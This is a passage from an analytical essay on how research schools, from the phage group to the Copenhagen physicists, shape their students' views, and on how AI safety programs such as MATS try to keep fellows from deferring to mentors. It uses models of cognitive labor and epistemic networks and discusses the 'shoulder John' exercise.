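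The correction took about a year once the evidence was good. It might have taken much longer if nobody outside the phage group had kept studying lysogeny. Eugène and Elisabeth Wollman had studied it at the Pasteur Institute until the Germans arrested them during the war and deported them to their deaths (Lwoff, 1987, *This Week's Citation Classic*). In *Lambda history*, the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who with Esther Lederberg showed that bacteria inherit lambda along with particular genes, credits his interest to "BURNET's work, above all", meaning Macfarlane Burnet's research in Australia in the 1930s. The phage group could draw on work by people in Paris and Melbourne who had never agreed to study the same seven viruses.

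The group learned from its critics partly because it stayed in touch with them. The Wollmans' son Élie went to work at Caltech, and many of the American phage researchers later spent time at the Pasteur Institute.

Members of the group could have found a second effect much earlier, but their careful standardization hid it. Ultraviolet light damages bacteria and phages, but ordinary daylight helps undo the damage. Many researchers, including Delbrück, had measured survival after ultraviolet treatment but missed the effect because each always worked in the same light. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco found it because they left their dishes near a window only some of the time. Delbrück called this the "principle of limited sloppiness", though Kelner angrily denied that he had been sloppy.

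Delbrück said he had to emphasize the "limited" in "limited sloppiness" to his own students, since most were too sloppy already. But a field can discover unexpected effects without sloppy researchers. If one careful laboratory always works by the window and another always works in the dark, the effect of light will appear when they compare their results.

### Did Copenhagen shut out its rivals?

Delbrück had been part of an earlier school. He worked in Copenhagen as a young physicist, and the *Interview with Max Delbruck* (1979) credits Niels Bohr with inspiring his move into biology. Bohr's institute opened in 1921, and young physicists from many countries spent months or years there while they and others worked out quantum mechanics.

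Quantum mechanics predicts the results of measurements on atoms extremely well, but physicists still disagree about what the atoms are doing between measurements. The Copenhagen interpretation holds, roughly, that a particle has no definite position until someone measures it. In 1927 Louis de Broglie proposed instead that particles always have positions and that a wave guides them. He soon gave up the idea, but David Bohm developed it into a full theory in 1952. Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, but most physicists ignored or dismissed it.

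Historians disagree about how much Bohr's circle helped make the Copenhagen view of quantum mechanics the standard one. James Cushing (1994), in *Quantum Mechanics*, argued that it won partly through historical accident, and that a theory like Bohm's could have won instead if events had happened in a different order. Mara Beller (1999), in *Quantum Dialogue*, accused the Copenhagen physicists of presenting their view as inevitable and their critics as people who hadn't understood it.

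In *Who Invented the "Copenhagen Interpretation"?*, Don Howard (2004) argues that Werner Heisenberg largely invented the unified "Copenhagen interpretation" in the 1950s and that Bohr's own position was quite different, so there was no single shared view to impose. The two men had certainly argued in 1927, when Bohr objected to parts of Heisenberg's paper on the uncertainty principle.

Howard's account weakens the claim that everyone in Copenhagen thought alike, but they may still have shut out rivals, since people who disagree with one another can all dismiss the same outsider. Bohr's institute was not the only reason rival theories were neglected. John von Neumann, who did not belong to Bohr's school, published a proof in 1932 that many physicists took to rule out theories like de Broglie's. Grete Hermann pointed out a gap in the proof in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed until John Bell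 criticized it in the 1960s. Most physicists also had little practical reason to care, since both views led to the same predictions.

The neglect probably did slow physics down. Bohm's theory led Bell to ask whether any theory of this kind must let distant particles affect each other instantly. In 1964 he proved that theories without such influences must predict different results from quantum mechanics in certain experiments. Physicists have carried out these experiments since the 1970s, and the results have agreed with quantum mechanics. Bell's proof came 37 years after de Broglie's proposal. If more people had worked on the proposal, they might have found the proof sooner, although nobody can show that they would have.

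Even these experiments couldn't distinguish Bohm's theory from the Copenhagen interpretation, because Bohm's theory includes the instant influences. Bohm had nothing like the flask of bursting bacteria that Lwoff could show a skeptic, so his theory's reception depended much more on what influential physicists thought was worth their time.

### Students who leave their mentor's topics

Famous schools are a poor sample, so it helps to look at many ordinary apprenticeships. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) draws on academic family trees covering nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.17 million papers between 1960 and 2017.

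One study compared future winners of scientific prizes with other mentors who had similar records and attracted similar students. The students trained before the prize was awarded, so the mentor's fame as a winner couldn't have attracted them or helped them during their training. Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as the other mentors' students to win prizes themselves, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field. The most successful students worked on their own topics rather than continuing their mentor's research, and wrote at most a small fraction of their papers with the mentor.

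The results make more sense if good mentors pass on skills that students can use elsewhere, such as recognizing a good problem or presenting a result, than if they mainly hand down conclusions or a favorite topic. In the second case, one would expect the students who stayed closest to do best.

The evidence about leaving a mentor's topic is weaker than the evidence about mentors. The matching makes the mentors and their incoming students comparable, but the students then choose their own topics. Able students may be more willing to leave a mentor's topic and more likely to find a job that allows it, and they might have done equally well by staying. Prizes also tend to reward originality, so a study that measures success by prizes will favor people who choose a different topic from their mentor's. The two-to-fourfold difference is between students of different mentors, so it does not measure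 the benefit of changing topic.

Some statistical evidence also supports training in several laboratories, as Kekulé did. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in neuroscience and other biomedical fields, who had trained under one mentor as graduate students and another as postdocs. Success meant an academic career, a much lower standard than a major prize. Researchers did better if their two mentors had different expertise and they combined both kinds in their own work. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the graduate one, and the pattern held for at least forty years.

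"Determines" in the title is too strong because nobody assigned these researchers their second mentor. A confident student may seek out an unfamiliar laboratory, and a good student is more likely to be accepted there. Combining two approaches is also difficult, so the people who manage it may be those who would have succeeded with either one. A more convincing test would use students who changed mentors for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as the first mentor retiring or moving abroad.

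Still, both studies suggest that a strong apprenticeship needn't leave students thinking like their teacher. Several AI safety programs already give people a second set of teachers, for example when an ARENA graduate becomes a MATS fellow. This helps in the way Liénard and colleagues describe only if the second set knows something different from the first.

### When a shared method carries a conclusion with it

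Shared methods, and not only shared conclusions, can mislead a scientific school. Giessen and Glasgow fit fairly well with the idea that only shared conclusions cause trouble, but the phage group doesn't. Its members had agreed on which phages to study, and this made it easy to believe, wrongly, that all phages kill their hosts, because comparable experiments on T1 to T7 would have kept giving that result.

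Teachers also blur the distinction by passing on more than methods and conclusions. Servos suggests that technique is a small part of what students learn from a master, and that guidance about a field's problems may matter far more. Delbrück, for instance, was impatient with biochemistry because he thought it would never explain how a gene copies itself. In 1978 he still defended much of that judgment, but admitted he had been "glib and arrogant" about it. A student could pick up this attitude without accepting any particular result, and then never learn the biochemistry needed to check whether Delbrück was right.

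Agreement about methods therefore seems fairly safe as long as people elsewhere use different methods and can produce results that the group will accept. Lwoff did both, and Delbrück changed his mind. Bohm used different methods but could not produce results that the group would accept.

AI safety has questions of both kinds. If every fellow in a cohort studies the same few language models with the same tools, they can check one another's results, much as the phage workers did. But they will all miss any behavior those models never show, until someone demonstrates it in a different model. That is a good reason to share tools and vary the models. It is harder to settle whether today's methods will work on systems more capable than any that exist, because no experiment on current models can fully answer that. On such questions, an outsider may be right for decades without being able to prove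 it, so a field needs a reason other than proof to keep people working on unpopular answers.

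## When does agreement help a research field, and when does it harm it?

One reason to keep some people working on an unpopular approach is that an extra person on the popular one may add very little. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by studying it with X-rays or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays and never find the structure, which only model building would have revealed.

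Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better to divide. Kitcher supposes that a method's chance of success grows with the number of people *n* who use it, but by less with each new person:

**p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))**

Here *p* is a method's chance of success with unlimited people, and *k* measures how quickly adding people raises the chance toward *p*. Suppose there are 60 chemists, *p* is 50 percent for X-rays and 30 percent for model building, *k* is 0.1, and at most one of the methods can work. If all 60 use X-rays, they have a 50 percent chance of finding the structure. The chance is highest, at 76 percent, when 33 use X-rays and 27 build models, even though all of them consider model building the worse method.

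Some chemists have to choose models over X-rays, and Kitcher thinks ambition might be enough to make them do it. If whoever finds the structure wins a prize, each person's chance of winning with X-rays falls as more people use them, so some will switch to models. With these numbers, chemists who care only about the prize end up with 39 on X-rays and 21 on models, and the community's chance of finding the structure is still 75 percent. But Kitcher assumes that the chemists know how promising each method is and how many people are using it. On his page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg writes that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes models like Kitcher's behave quite differently. The general case for dividing researchers between methods is therefore more believable than any particular split.

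Kitcher also distinguishes believing a theory from working on it. Everyone in a field could think interpretability is the most promising agenda and still divide their work among ten agendas. Shared beliefs do harm mainly when they lead people to choose the same work. They often will, because few people want to spend years on something they expect to fail. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists thought physics ruled out continental drift. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it.

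### How many agendas are too many?

Suppose each alignment agenda has a 5 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 19 percent with four agendas (1 − 0.95⁴) and 64 percent with 20.

A field that pursues more agendas has fewer people for each. With 60 researchers, 20 agendas get three people each, while four agendas get 15 each. If each trio has a 5 percent chance of success, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 20 agendas succeeds. To match that, each of the four larger groups would need about a 23 percent chance, which is also the chance that at least one of five separate trios succeeds. So concentrating people helps only if 15 people working together are more likely to succeed than five trios working apart.

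Sometimes they will, because an agenda may need shared software, several kinds of expertise, and enough colleagues to catch mistakes. Kitcher's second formula describes a method that makes slow progress until it has a critical mass of people:

**p(n) = p(3x² − 2x³), where x = n/s**

Here *s* is the number of people at which an agenda is fully staffed, so adding more doesn't help. In this made-up example, *s* is 15 and each fully staffed agenda has a 20 percent chance of success.

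| Agendas | People on each | Chance for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 15 | 20% | 59% |
| 5 | 12 | 18% | 63% |
| 10 | 6 | 7% | 52% |
| 20 | 3 | 2% | 34% |

Five agendas do best here, but even 20 badly staffed agendas do better than putting everyone on one. Nobody knows how progress in real alignment research depends on the number of people working on an agenda, and the relationship must differ between agendas. One person can make progress on a theorem, while an experiment on a large model may need a team.

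A program that persuades people to drop a few hopeless topics could therefore help the field, provided they don't all switch to the same one. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* describes a similar trade-off in simulated populations that learn skills from one another. As connections per person increased, the population went from knowing many skills badly to knowing fewer skills well, with a sudden change at about five connections.

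The 64 percent also depends on the agendas failing for separate reasons. Suppose all 20 rely on one assumption about future AI systems that has a 50 percent chance of being false. Every agenda fails if the assumption is false, and each has a 10 percent chance of succeeding if it is true, so each still has a 5 percent chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 44 percent. People from one cohort can join 20 different projects and still all rely on an assumption they learned in the program.

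### Sixty people who count as nine

A similar problem affects a field's judgments. Averaging many people's estimates cancels out their errors only if the errors differ. If *n* people are equally accurate and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If one person's error has variance *v*, the error of the group's average has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* independent people, the variance would be *v*/*m*, and setting the two variances equal gives *m*.

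Sixty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as about 8.7 independent people, and at a correlation of 0.3 they count as about 3.2. Recruiting more people of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is about 3.3 at a correlation of 0.3.

The relevant correlation is between people's errors. A program that makes people think more alike may still improve the group's judgment by making each of them more accurate. If a residency raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 but halves everyone's typical error, the variance of the group's average falls by about a third. With the same rise in correlation, the variance would stay the same if the typical error fell by about 39 percent. Teaching might well reduce errors that much on questions about how today's models work, but probably not on forecasts about superintelligence.

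### Less communication, better answers?

People may also agree too early, before anyone has tested the alternatives. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this risk in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using a model that two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, had introduced. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors choosing between two drugs. Everyone knows that the old drug works 50 percent of the time. The new one works 50.1 percent of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9. The simulation then runs as follows:

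1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better.
2. Doctors who think it more likely than not give the new drug to 1,000 patients. The rest use the old drug, which teaches them nothing about the new one.
3. All the doctors see their own results and those of their neighbors in the network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until everyone has given up on the new drug or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

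Suppose a doctor is 53 percent confident that a new drug is better than the old one, and a neighbor reports that it worked for only 480 of 1,000 patients. A result at least this bad happens about one time in ten, even though the new drug is in fact better. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by about 0.85, which lowers her confidence to 49 percent, and she goes back to the old drug.

If all the doctors see this result, several may give up on the new drug at once. Once nobody is using it, nobody can find out that they were wrong. If the doctors form a ring, in which each hears from only two others, most of them miss the bad result and some keep testing. This is *transient diversity*, variety that lasts long enough for the community to test the alternatives. With ten doctors, the chance of settling on the better drug is about 89 percent when everyone is connected and about 97 percent in a ring,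 although the ring takes longer.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other settings and found that the benefit usually disappeared. With ten doctors, it shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and to nothing at 52.5 percent. It also shrank when doctors collected more data per round. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, the fully connected group chose correctly 99.12 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the ring. But the fully connected group took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for the ring.

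So limited communication helps only on hard problems, with few researchers, little data and nearly equal options. Rosenstock and colleagues think it would be strange to withhold data from people under these conditions. They would rather have researchers keep investigating both options or demand more evidence before giving one up. In a related model, when people sometimes tried the option they thought worse, the connected groups did better than the rings. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compare reducing contact with four other ways to prevent early agreement and find that greater accuracy often requires a lot of resources.

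Alignment research seems to meet the conditions for the effect better than most sciences, because the field is small and researchers can rarely tell which of two agendas would work better on a future system. But the model also assumes that every trial of the new drug gives some evidence about which drug is better. If no experiment on current AI systems bears on a question, isolated researchers will stay diverse without learning anything. The model is most relevant to questions that current experiments can inform but not easily settle, such as whether a monitoring method will still work on next year's AI systems.

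### What happened when people tried it

Experiments with people have also had mixed results. Mason and Watts (2012) placed people in eight different networks and had them search a hidden landscape for the best solution. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports that the networks that spread information faster did better. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) adds that they did better even on complex landscapes, where one would most expect variety to help. In an earlier simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, however, networks that spread information more slowly did better in the long run.

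*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports a later experiment, a data science competition in which groups with slow communication networks found better solutions than groups with faster ones in every trial. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) concludes that the experiments generally support the view that variety helps with difficult problems. However, he counts Mason and Watts's experiment as supporting evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the other descriptions of it.

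Barkoczi and Galesic argue that both results can occur, depending on how people copy one another. If everyone immediately copies the best solution they can see, a fast network may leave the whole group with the first decent answer. If they copy what most of their neighbors do, good ideas spread more slowly and a fast network does less harm. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) similarly reports that groups do best when either the network or the copying rule speeds the spread of ideas and the other slows it. The organizer of a residency can't do much to stop housemates from talking, but may be able to affect how quickly they drop their own projects for someone else's.

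To test the effect of partial connection, Derex and Boyd (2016) had groups of six people try to invent virtual chemical compounds, with each level of compound building on the one before. In some groups all six worked together, and in others they worked in three pairs that swapped members twice. *Collective minds* reports that the groups split into pairs reached higher levels. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that partly separated groups can arrive at different solutions and then combine them. Groups that never meet can't combine their solutions. Partial separation might therefore not help on a task with nothing to combine.

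Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people saw their partners' answers in every round, some saw them occasionally, and some never saw them. Seeing the answers in every round raised the average quality, but people who never saw them found the best route more often. Those who saw them occasionally got most of both benefits. A residency could apply this by giving fellows a few weeks to develop their own projects before they compare them. But the participants could measure the length of any route they found, which is much easier than judging whether an alignment project is promising.

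### Copying what looks successful

In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated scientists who collect data about an artificial world and build theories to predict it. Scientists with poor theories copy parts of a colleague's. They can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they already have, whereas Louis and Dubova can compare it with the whole artificial world.

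Across 2,301 simulations, when scientists had a stronger preference for copying theories that looked successful, the worst theories improved, the best ones got worse, and the average hardly changed. In the 25% of simulations with the strongest preference, scientists' predictions about the same phenomenon differed about a quarter as much as in those with the weakest. This copying helps a field when weak research is the main danger, for example when a company might rely on a bad safety test, but harms it when the field needs one excellent idea and can ignore the failures.

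Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, gave simulated research teams 20 yes-or-no decisions about their methods. On ten of these, teams could consult an AI system that recommended whatever the best team was doing. Consulting it reduced variety by about 25 percent on average and usually produced early gains. The gains lasted when those ten decisions had little to do with the other ten and teams consulted the system only moderately. When the decisions were closely connected, teams copied choices that didn't suit the rest of their work, and performance stagnated or fell. Advice that took account of each team's other choices helped under a much wider range of conditions.

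A common syllabus is a bit like the uniform AI system. This matters little when the syllabus teaches basic skills, such as building a transformer. Recommending the same project to everyone is riskier, because a good project for a physicist who can prove theorems may be a poor one for an experienced engineer.

But copying conclusions isn't always worse than copying methods. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated a dispute about burning. One theory held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and the other that it takes in oxygen. Half the agents could see how much gas a burning material absorbed, which both theories predicted equally well. The other half could see whether the material got heavier, which only the oxygen theory predicted.

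When agents shared only what each theory predicted, those watching the gas continued to favor phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favored each theory, both halves came to favor oxygen. This looks like deference, and it helped because the other half had better evidence. The agents also kept track of both theories, so they could change their minds when the evidence changed. A fellow who adopts a housemate's conclusion without learning the alternative is less able to change their mind, and may not know whether the housemate has any evidence.

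### When the cohort goes home

Members of a residential cohort start out almost all connected to one another and then disperse. In most of the models, the opposite order works better. In a foraging simulation, *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025) found that groups searched most efficiently when several clusters explored separately at first and merged later. A cohort drawn from ecology, physics and philosophy may still come close to this pattern, because its members have already spent years exploring separately. Recent graduates who all discovered AI safety through the same reading enter the residency before they have done most of their exploring.

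Participants who scatter after a program can't undo every early mistake by doing so. In Zollman's model, a drug that every doctor has abandoned stays abandoned even if the doctors then move to different towns. If 30 fellows all leave convinced that an agenda is hopeless, none of them will produce the evidence that could change their minds. It would have to come from new colleagues who are still working on the agenda.

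If some disagreement survives, scattering the alumni mostly works better in the models. Alumni would work apart, hear different arguments, and compare results when they met at conferences, much like the people with occasional contact in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2024) finds that when conditions change quickly enough, a network of only strong ties does little better in the long run than choosing at random. Networks that combine strong and weak ties do better. A cohort whose members move apart but stay in touch would have both kinds of tie, which should help in a field whose techniques can become obsolete within months.

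But scattering people can also cause unusual ideas to die out. *Group dynamics shape contagion onsets and multistable active phases under collective reinforcement* (2026) models ideas that people adopt only after repeated encouragement from a group, and finds that such ideas spread poorly when people change groups quickly. Kitcher similarly argues that one person who leaves the popular method may achieve nothing, while a laboratory director who brings a whole team can make the alternative viable. If a cohort develops a strange but promising agenda, four alumni who take jobs together may give it a better chance than 30 who each mention it to new colleagues.

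If most alumni instead join the same few employers, they keep talking every day, now also with people from other cohorts. If the employers have different approaches and keep some distance from each other, the field can stay varied even if everyone within each organization agrees, as in the example of the two houses whose mentors disagreed. If the employers share an approach, the field becomes close to one fully connected network, which would settle easy questions quickly but be more likely to drop a good option too soon on hard ones.

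The effective-number formula gives a rough idea of how much correlated errors matter. The table assumes 60 alumni, with a correlation of 0.3 between the errors of colleagues at the same employer. The errors of people at different employers are uncorrelated in the middle column and, because of the residency, have a correlation of 0.1 in the last column.

| Where the 60 alumni work | Effective number, no correlation between employers | Effective number, correlation of 0.1 between employers |
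|---|---|---|
| One employer | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Three employers, 20 at each | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Fifteen employers, 4 at each | 31.6 | 8.0 |

Scattering alumni multiplies the effective number by almost ten if the residency left them with no shared errors, but by only two and a half if it left them with a few. Alumni who all consult the same AI system about their research might also keep making the same mistakes after they scatter.

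## How do AI safety programs pass on views, and how do they guard against deference?

Alumni are more likely to make different mistakes if they learned what their mentors know without adopting all their mentors' beliefs. MATS has tried to teach people this way since at least 2023, when it replied to several criticisms of fast-growing training programs. One worry was that participants would defer to their mentors and never examine important assumptions, which would weaken the whole field's reasoning.

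MATS told its scholars to "download but don't defer". Downloading a mentor's view means learning it well enough to explain it and to predict what the mentor would think of a new case. A scholar who has downloaded the argument for interpretability can present it convincingly and still think it is wrong.

MATS also changed what scholars had to do and whom they met, since a slogan probably wouldn't achieve much by itself. One month into the in-person phase, each scholar had to submit a research plan that named a threat model, explained how the project would help, and listed outputs and deadlines. The seminars included speakers with opposing views on alignment. Scholars generally shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups. Support staff played no part in evaluating scholars, so scholars could bring them problems they wouldn't take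 to their mentors. Several scholars switched mentors when their interests diverged.

Housing people from different streams together makes a mentor's view more likely to be challenged, because someone from an AI control stream has to defend control to housemates who work on other things. But it may not keep the cohort's views varied, because in the averaging models, contact between groups pulls their average views together.

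MATS also pointed out that scholars spend far more time with one another than with their mentors, but time is a poor measure of influence. In MATS's evaluation of its summer 2023 cohort, 61 percent of scholars said that at least half the program's value had come from their mentor.

### Ignoring the experts or copying them

In the discussion that followed, MATS's side described two opposite ways to fail. In the first, nobody learns what the experts think, and the field fills with naive, overconfident ideas. This wouldn't even make the field more original, since novices might all make the same basic mistakes. To guard against this, MATS selected scholars who could absorb a mentor's view and encouraged them to do so. In the second, everyone absorbs the experts' views and defers to them, and the field gets stuck with the experts' assumptions. To guard against that, MATS had scholars examine their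 assumptions and argue with their peers.

One reader thought MATS was worrying too much about the second failure, because newcomers who learn that deference is bad may rely instead on equally inexperienced peers, which will make their ideas worse. The reader wanted more mentors who were willing to teach. The argument seems right for questions where the mentor knows more, such as how to run an experiment, but it is less convincing for forecasts about superintelligence, where five years of experience may not have made anyone much more accurate.

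By 2025 MATS was also hearing the opposite complaint, that many fellows finished the program unable to explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS disputes this. If the critics are even partly right, some fellows learn a mentor's method without hearing why the mentor thinks it matters. Those fellows would still work on the mentor's agenda, even though they don't share the beliefs behind it.

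### Who decides what fellows work on?

MATS influences the range of views in a cohort mostly through the mentors it accepts. It describes its selection process as a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisors, advisors rate mentors, mentors choose scholars, and scholars often choose their own projects. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors and wanted 223 scholars in total, but MATS had places for 80.

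Twelve advisors rated the applicants to MATS from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas of expertise. MATS accepted nearly everyone who averaged 7 or more. It then chose some who averaged between 5 and 7 to increase the variety of research, partly because it suspected its advisors had biases. Six of the 12 advisors worked on AI control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and only one worked on agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealized agents.

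| Track | Mentor applicants | Accepted mentors | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21% | 29% | 31% |
| Interpretability | 28% | 18% | 23% |
| Evaluations | 16% | 21% | 22% |
| Agency | 17% | 16% | 13% |
| Governance | 17% | 16% | 10% |

Control's share grew and interpretability's shrank, but the overall variety barely changed. The chance that two people picked at random were in the same track was about 20 percent for mentor applicants, 19 percent for accepted mentors and 22 percent for scholars. However, the tracks are very broad, and people in different tracks can share an assumption. Every advisor might also have scored a mentor with a very unusual agenda below 5, in which case the adjustment for variety wouldn't have helped.

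One reader objected that statistics about the advisors didn't let outsiders judge the chain, and asked for names. MATS had promised the advisors anonymity so they would rate people honestly. It later named 10 of the 12, with their consent, and five more who joined for summer 2025. People who know the field can now judge the advisors' likely biases, but they can't tell how the advisors rated anyone.

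Selection of fellows has become more centralized. Before summer 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for that summer's cohort and went through a central review, which used language models to screen and score applications. About 600 applicants reached the mentors, who made about 120 offers. When each stream sets its own standard, an applicant one mentor finds misguided may appeal to another. A central review can reject that applicant before either mentor sees the application.

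How much this matters depends on what the review rewards. One score measures the "alignment" of an applicant's theory of change, meaning their account of how their work would reduce the risk from AI. In its analysis, MATS calls the score an effective screen that takes few resources, and says reviewers shouldn't trust it blindly. The score should do little harm if it checks only that applicants have thought about the question, but if it rewards the answer MATS favors, it screens out applicants who disagree before the program begins. The same applies to the standardized test of "research taste" that MATS gave applicants to the empirical track for winter 2027.

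Once fellows arrive, how much freedom they have depends on their mentor. According to MATS's description of the summer 2026 program, most fellows have an independent project that they define with their mentor in the early weeks. The first milestone has usually been a project proposal or research plan, which means this 2023 measure has survived in some form. Fellows still share housing, and they can hear about each other's research at weekly lightning talks. It is unclear whether MATS still houses fellows from the same stream apart.

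Some fellows have much less choice. In one MATS stream, the mentor offers a set of projects and warns fellows not to expect to work on their own research idea. This differs sharply from the 2023 advice to "own" a project, but it may suit a novice whose own idea would have failed. Working on a mentor's project also needn't affect what a fellow believes.

Mentors also influence who gets the funded extension after the program. A fellow needs both the mentor's endorsement and a good assessment from reviewers, who judge the fellow's milestones without knowing whose they are. This blind review probably gives only partial protection to a fellow whose mentor dislikes their conclusions.

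Mentors' ratings may also discourage fellows from disagreeing. MATS mentors rate each fellow's skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". These ratings should be largely separate, but in MATS's 2026 analysis, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, a single factor accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in them. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. The pattern could also arise because the best fellows are good at everything, or because mentors underrate the skill of fellows who disagree with them about the mission. A fellow who suspects that mentors do this has a reason to keep quiet about disagreements.

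MATS evaluates itself regularly, but mostly on things other than its effect on participants' views. It surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. When asked what had made the difference, alumni most often named research or technical skill (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The reported outcomes are jobs, funding and publications, which don't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

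MATS came closest to testing scholars' reasoning in winter 2023–24, when it had alumni grade their research plans. The median score was 76 out of 100. An outside grader might notice that a scholar was repeating a mentor's argument without understanding it, but graduates of the same program are less likely to question an assumption that everyone there shares.

### Learning to predict John Wentworth

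John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who mentors at MATS, has tried to train people to learn how another researcher thinks without deferring to that researcher. *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes how he trained about a dozen people that summer. They spent two days on an exercise called "train a shoulder John", in which they built a mental model of Wentworth that they could use to predict how he would respond to an idea. They spent a third day doing the same with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent pessimist about alignment. They also looked for holes in one another's plans, and most of them changed projects several times.

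Wentworth thinks newcomers typically take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. His "very tentative and subjective impression" was that the program had saved the median participant about three years. He based this on the participants' project ideas, which seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person with three more years of experience.

Wentworth taught the participants and also judged them, which weakens this estimate. Participants who came to share his taste in research would have looked more mature to him whether or not his taste was right. Other experts might well have judged them differently. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, commented that some of the ideas Wentworth considered bad were reasonable research topics. Wentworth also suggested measuring how often people switch projects, because a switch usually means they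 have changed their mind about something. But people also switch projects to please a mentor, and he admitted that the measure would stop working if people began aiming for it.

Nicholas Kross, who was not in the program, commented that doing the "shoulder John" exercise with someone at a conference, along with a chance meeting with Yudkowsky, had led to dropping some bad ideas and studying the main problems in more depth.

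Other commenters worried that the training might discourage newcomers from questioning experienced researchers. Radford Neal pointed out that when an experienced researcher tells a newcomer why a plan fails, the reason might be mistaken, and the field might need someone who can see the mistake. He thought people would find it easier to question the reason if they read it in a paper than if they heard it from a mentor. Wentworth replied that he gave his mentees very little feedback on their ideas so that they wouldn't get used to deferring to him, and that such exercises worked best among peers. GeneSmith, a commenter who had raised a similar concern, accepted this answer.

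It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because peers who have all learned to predict Wentworth can repeat his mistakes to one another even when he is absent. Wentworth thinks one or two people should perhaps work on an unpromising idea to make the field's research more varied, but few participants may volunteer just after practicing how to find the flaws in such ideas.

The researcher Jan Kulveit made a different objection. His impression was that alignment research had probably suffered on average because too many people had trained their "shoulder Eliezers", imagined versions of Eliezer Yudkowsky that advise them. He thought this pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's ontology, the set of basic concepts he uses to describe a problem. He also thought that keeping the imagined advisor at a distance from one's own thinking might be the most important part of the exercise.

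Wentworth answered that he had chosen the idea of a shoulder advisor for this reason. In several conversations, a participant had said something, Wentworth had disagreed, and the participant had replied that their "John model" had predicted his disagreement. So the participant could state Wentworth's view and still reject it. Wentworth conceded that this wasn't quite direct evidence of a separate ontology.

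The concession matters because two people can disagree about every conclusion and still think about the problem in the same terms. A participant might reject Yudkowsky's pessimism but still picture a single superintelligent agent that humanity gets one chance to control. Their disagreement with him wouldn't show whether they had ever considered a different picture, in which many weaker systems gradually take over institutions. Kulveit was also talking about the field as a whole, so Wentworth's dozen participants might have avoided Yudkowsky's influence even if many other people hadn't.

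Part of the dispute would be easy to test. Suppose Wentworth and a participant separately judge 20 research proposals before the exercise and agree on 11. After the exercise they judge another 20, and the participant also predicts Wentworth's verdicts, getting 18 right. If the participant's own verdicts match his on about 11 of the new proposals, the participant has downloaded his view without deferring to it. If 18 match, the participant has either deferred or been persuaded. Wentworth could find out which by including an objection that sounds like one of his but contains a mistake. A participant who has learned to reason about such objections should be more likely to catch the mistake than one who has learned only to trust them.

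Testing for a shared ontology would need a comparison group. A program could randomly assign half its participants to learn to predict Wentworth and Yudkowsky, and the other half to learn to predict two researchers who see the problem very differently. Everyone would then describe in their own words what might go wrong with an unfamiliar plan. If readers who didn't know the groups could tell from the answers which advisors each person had studied, the exercise would be passing on concepts even to people who rejected the conclusions. If the readers couldn't tell, that would support Wentworth.

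Neither result would show whether the concepts were harmful. To find that out, someone would have to compare the two groups' research years later, using judges from more than one side.

### What participants report

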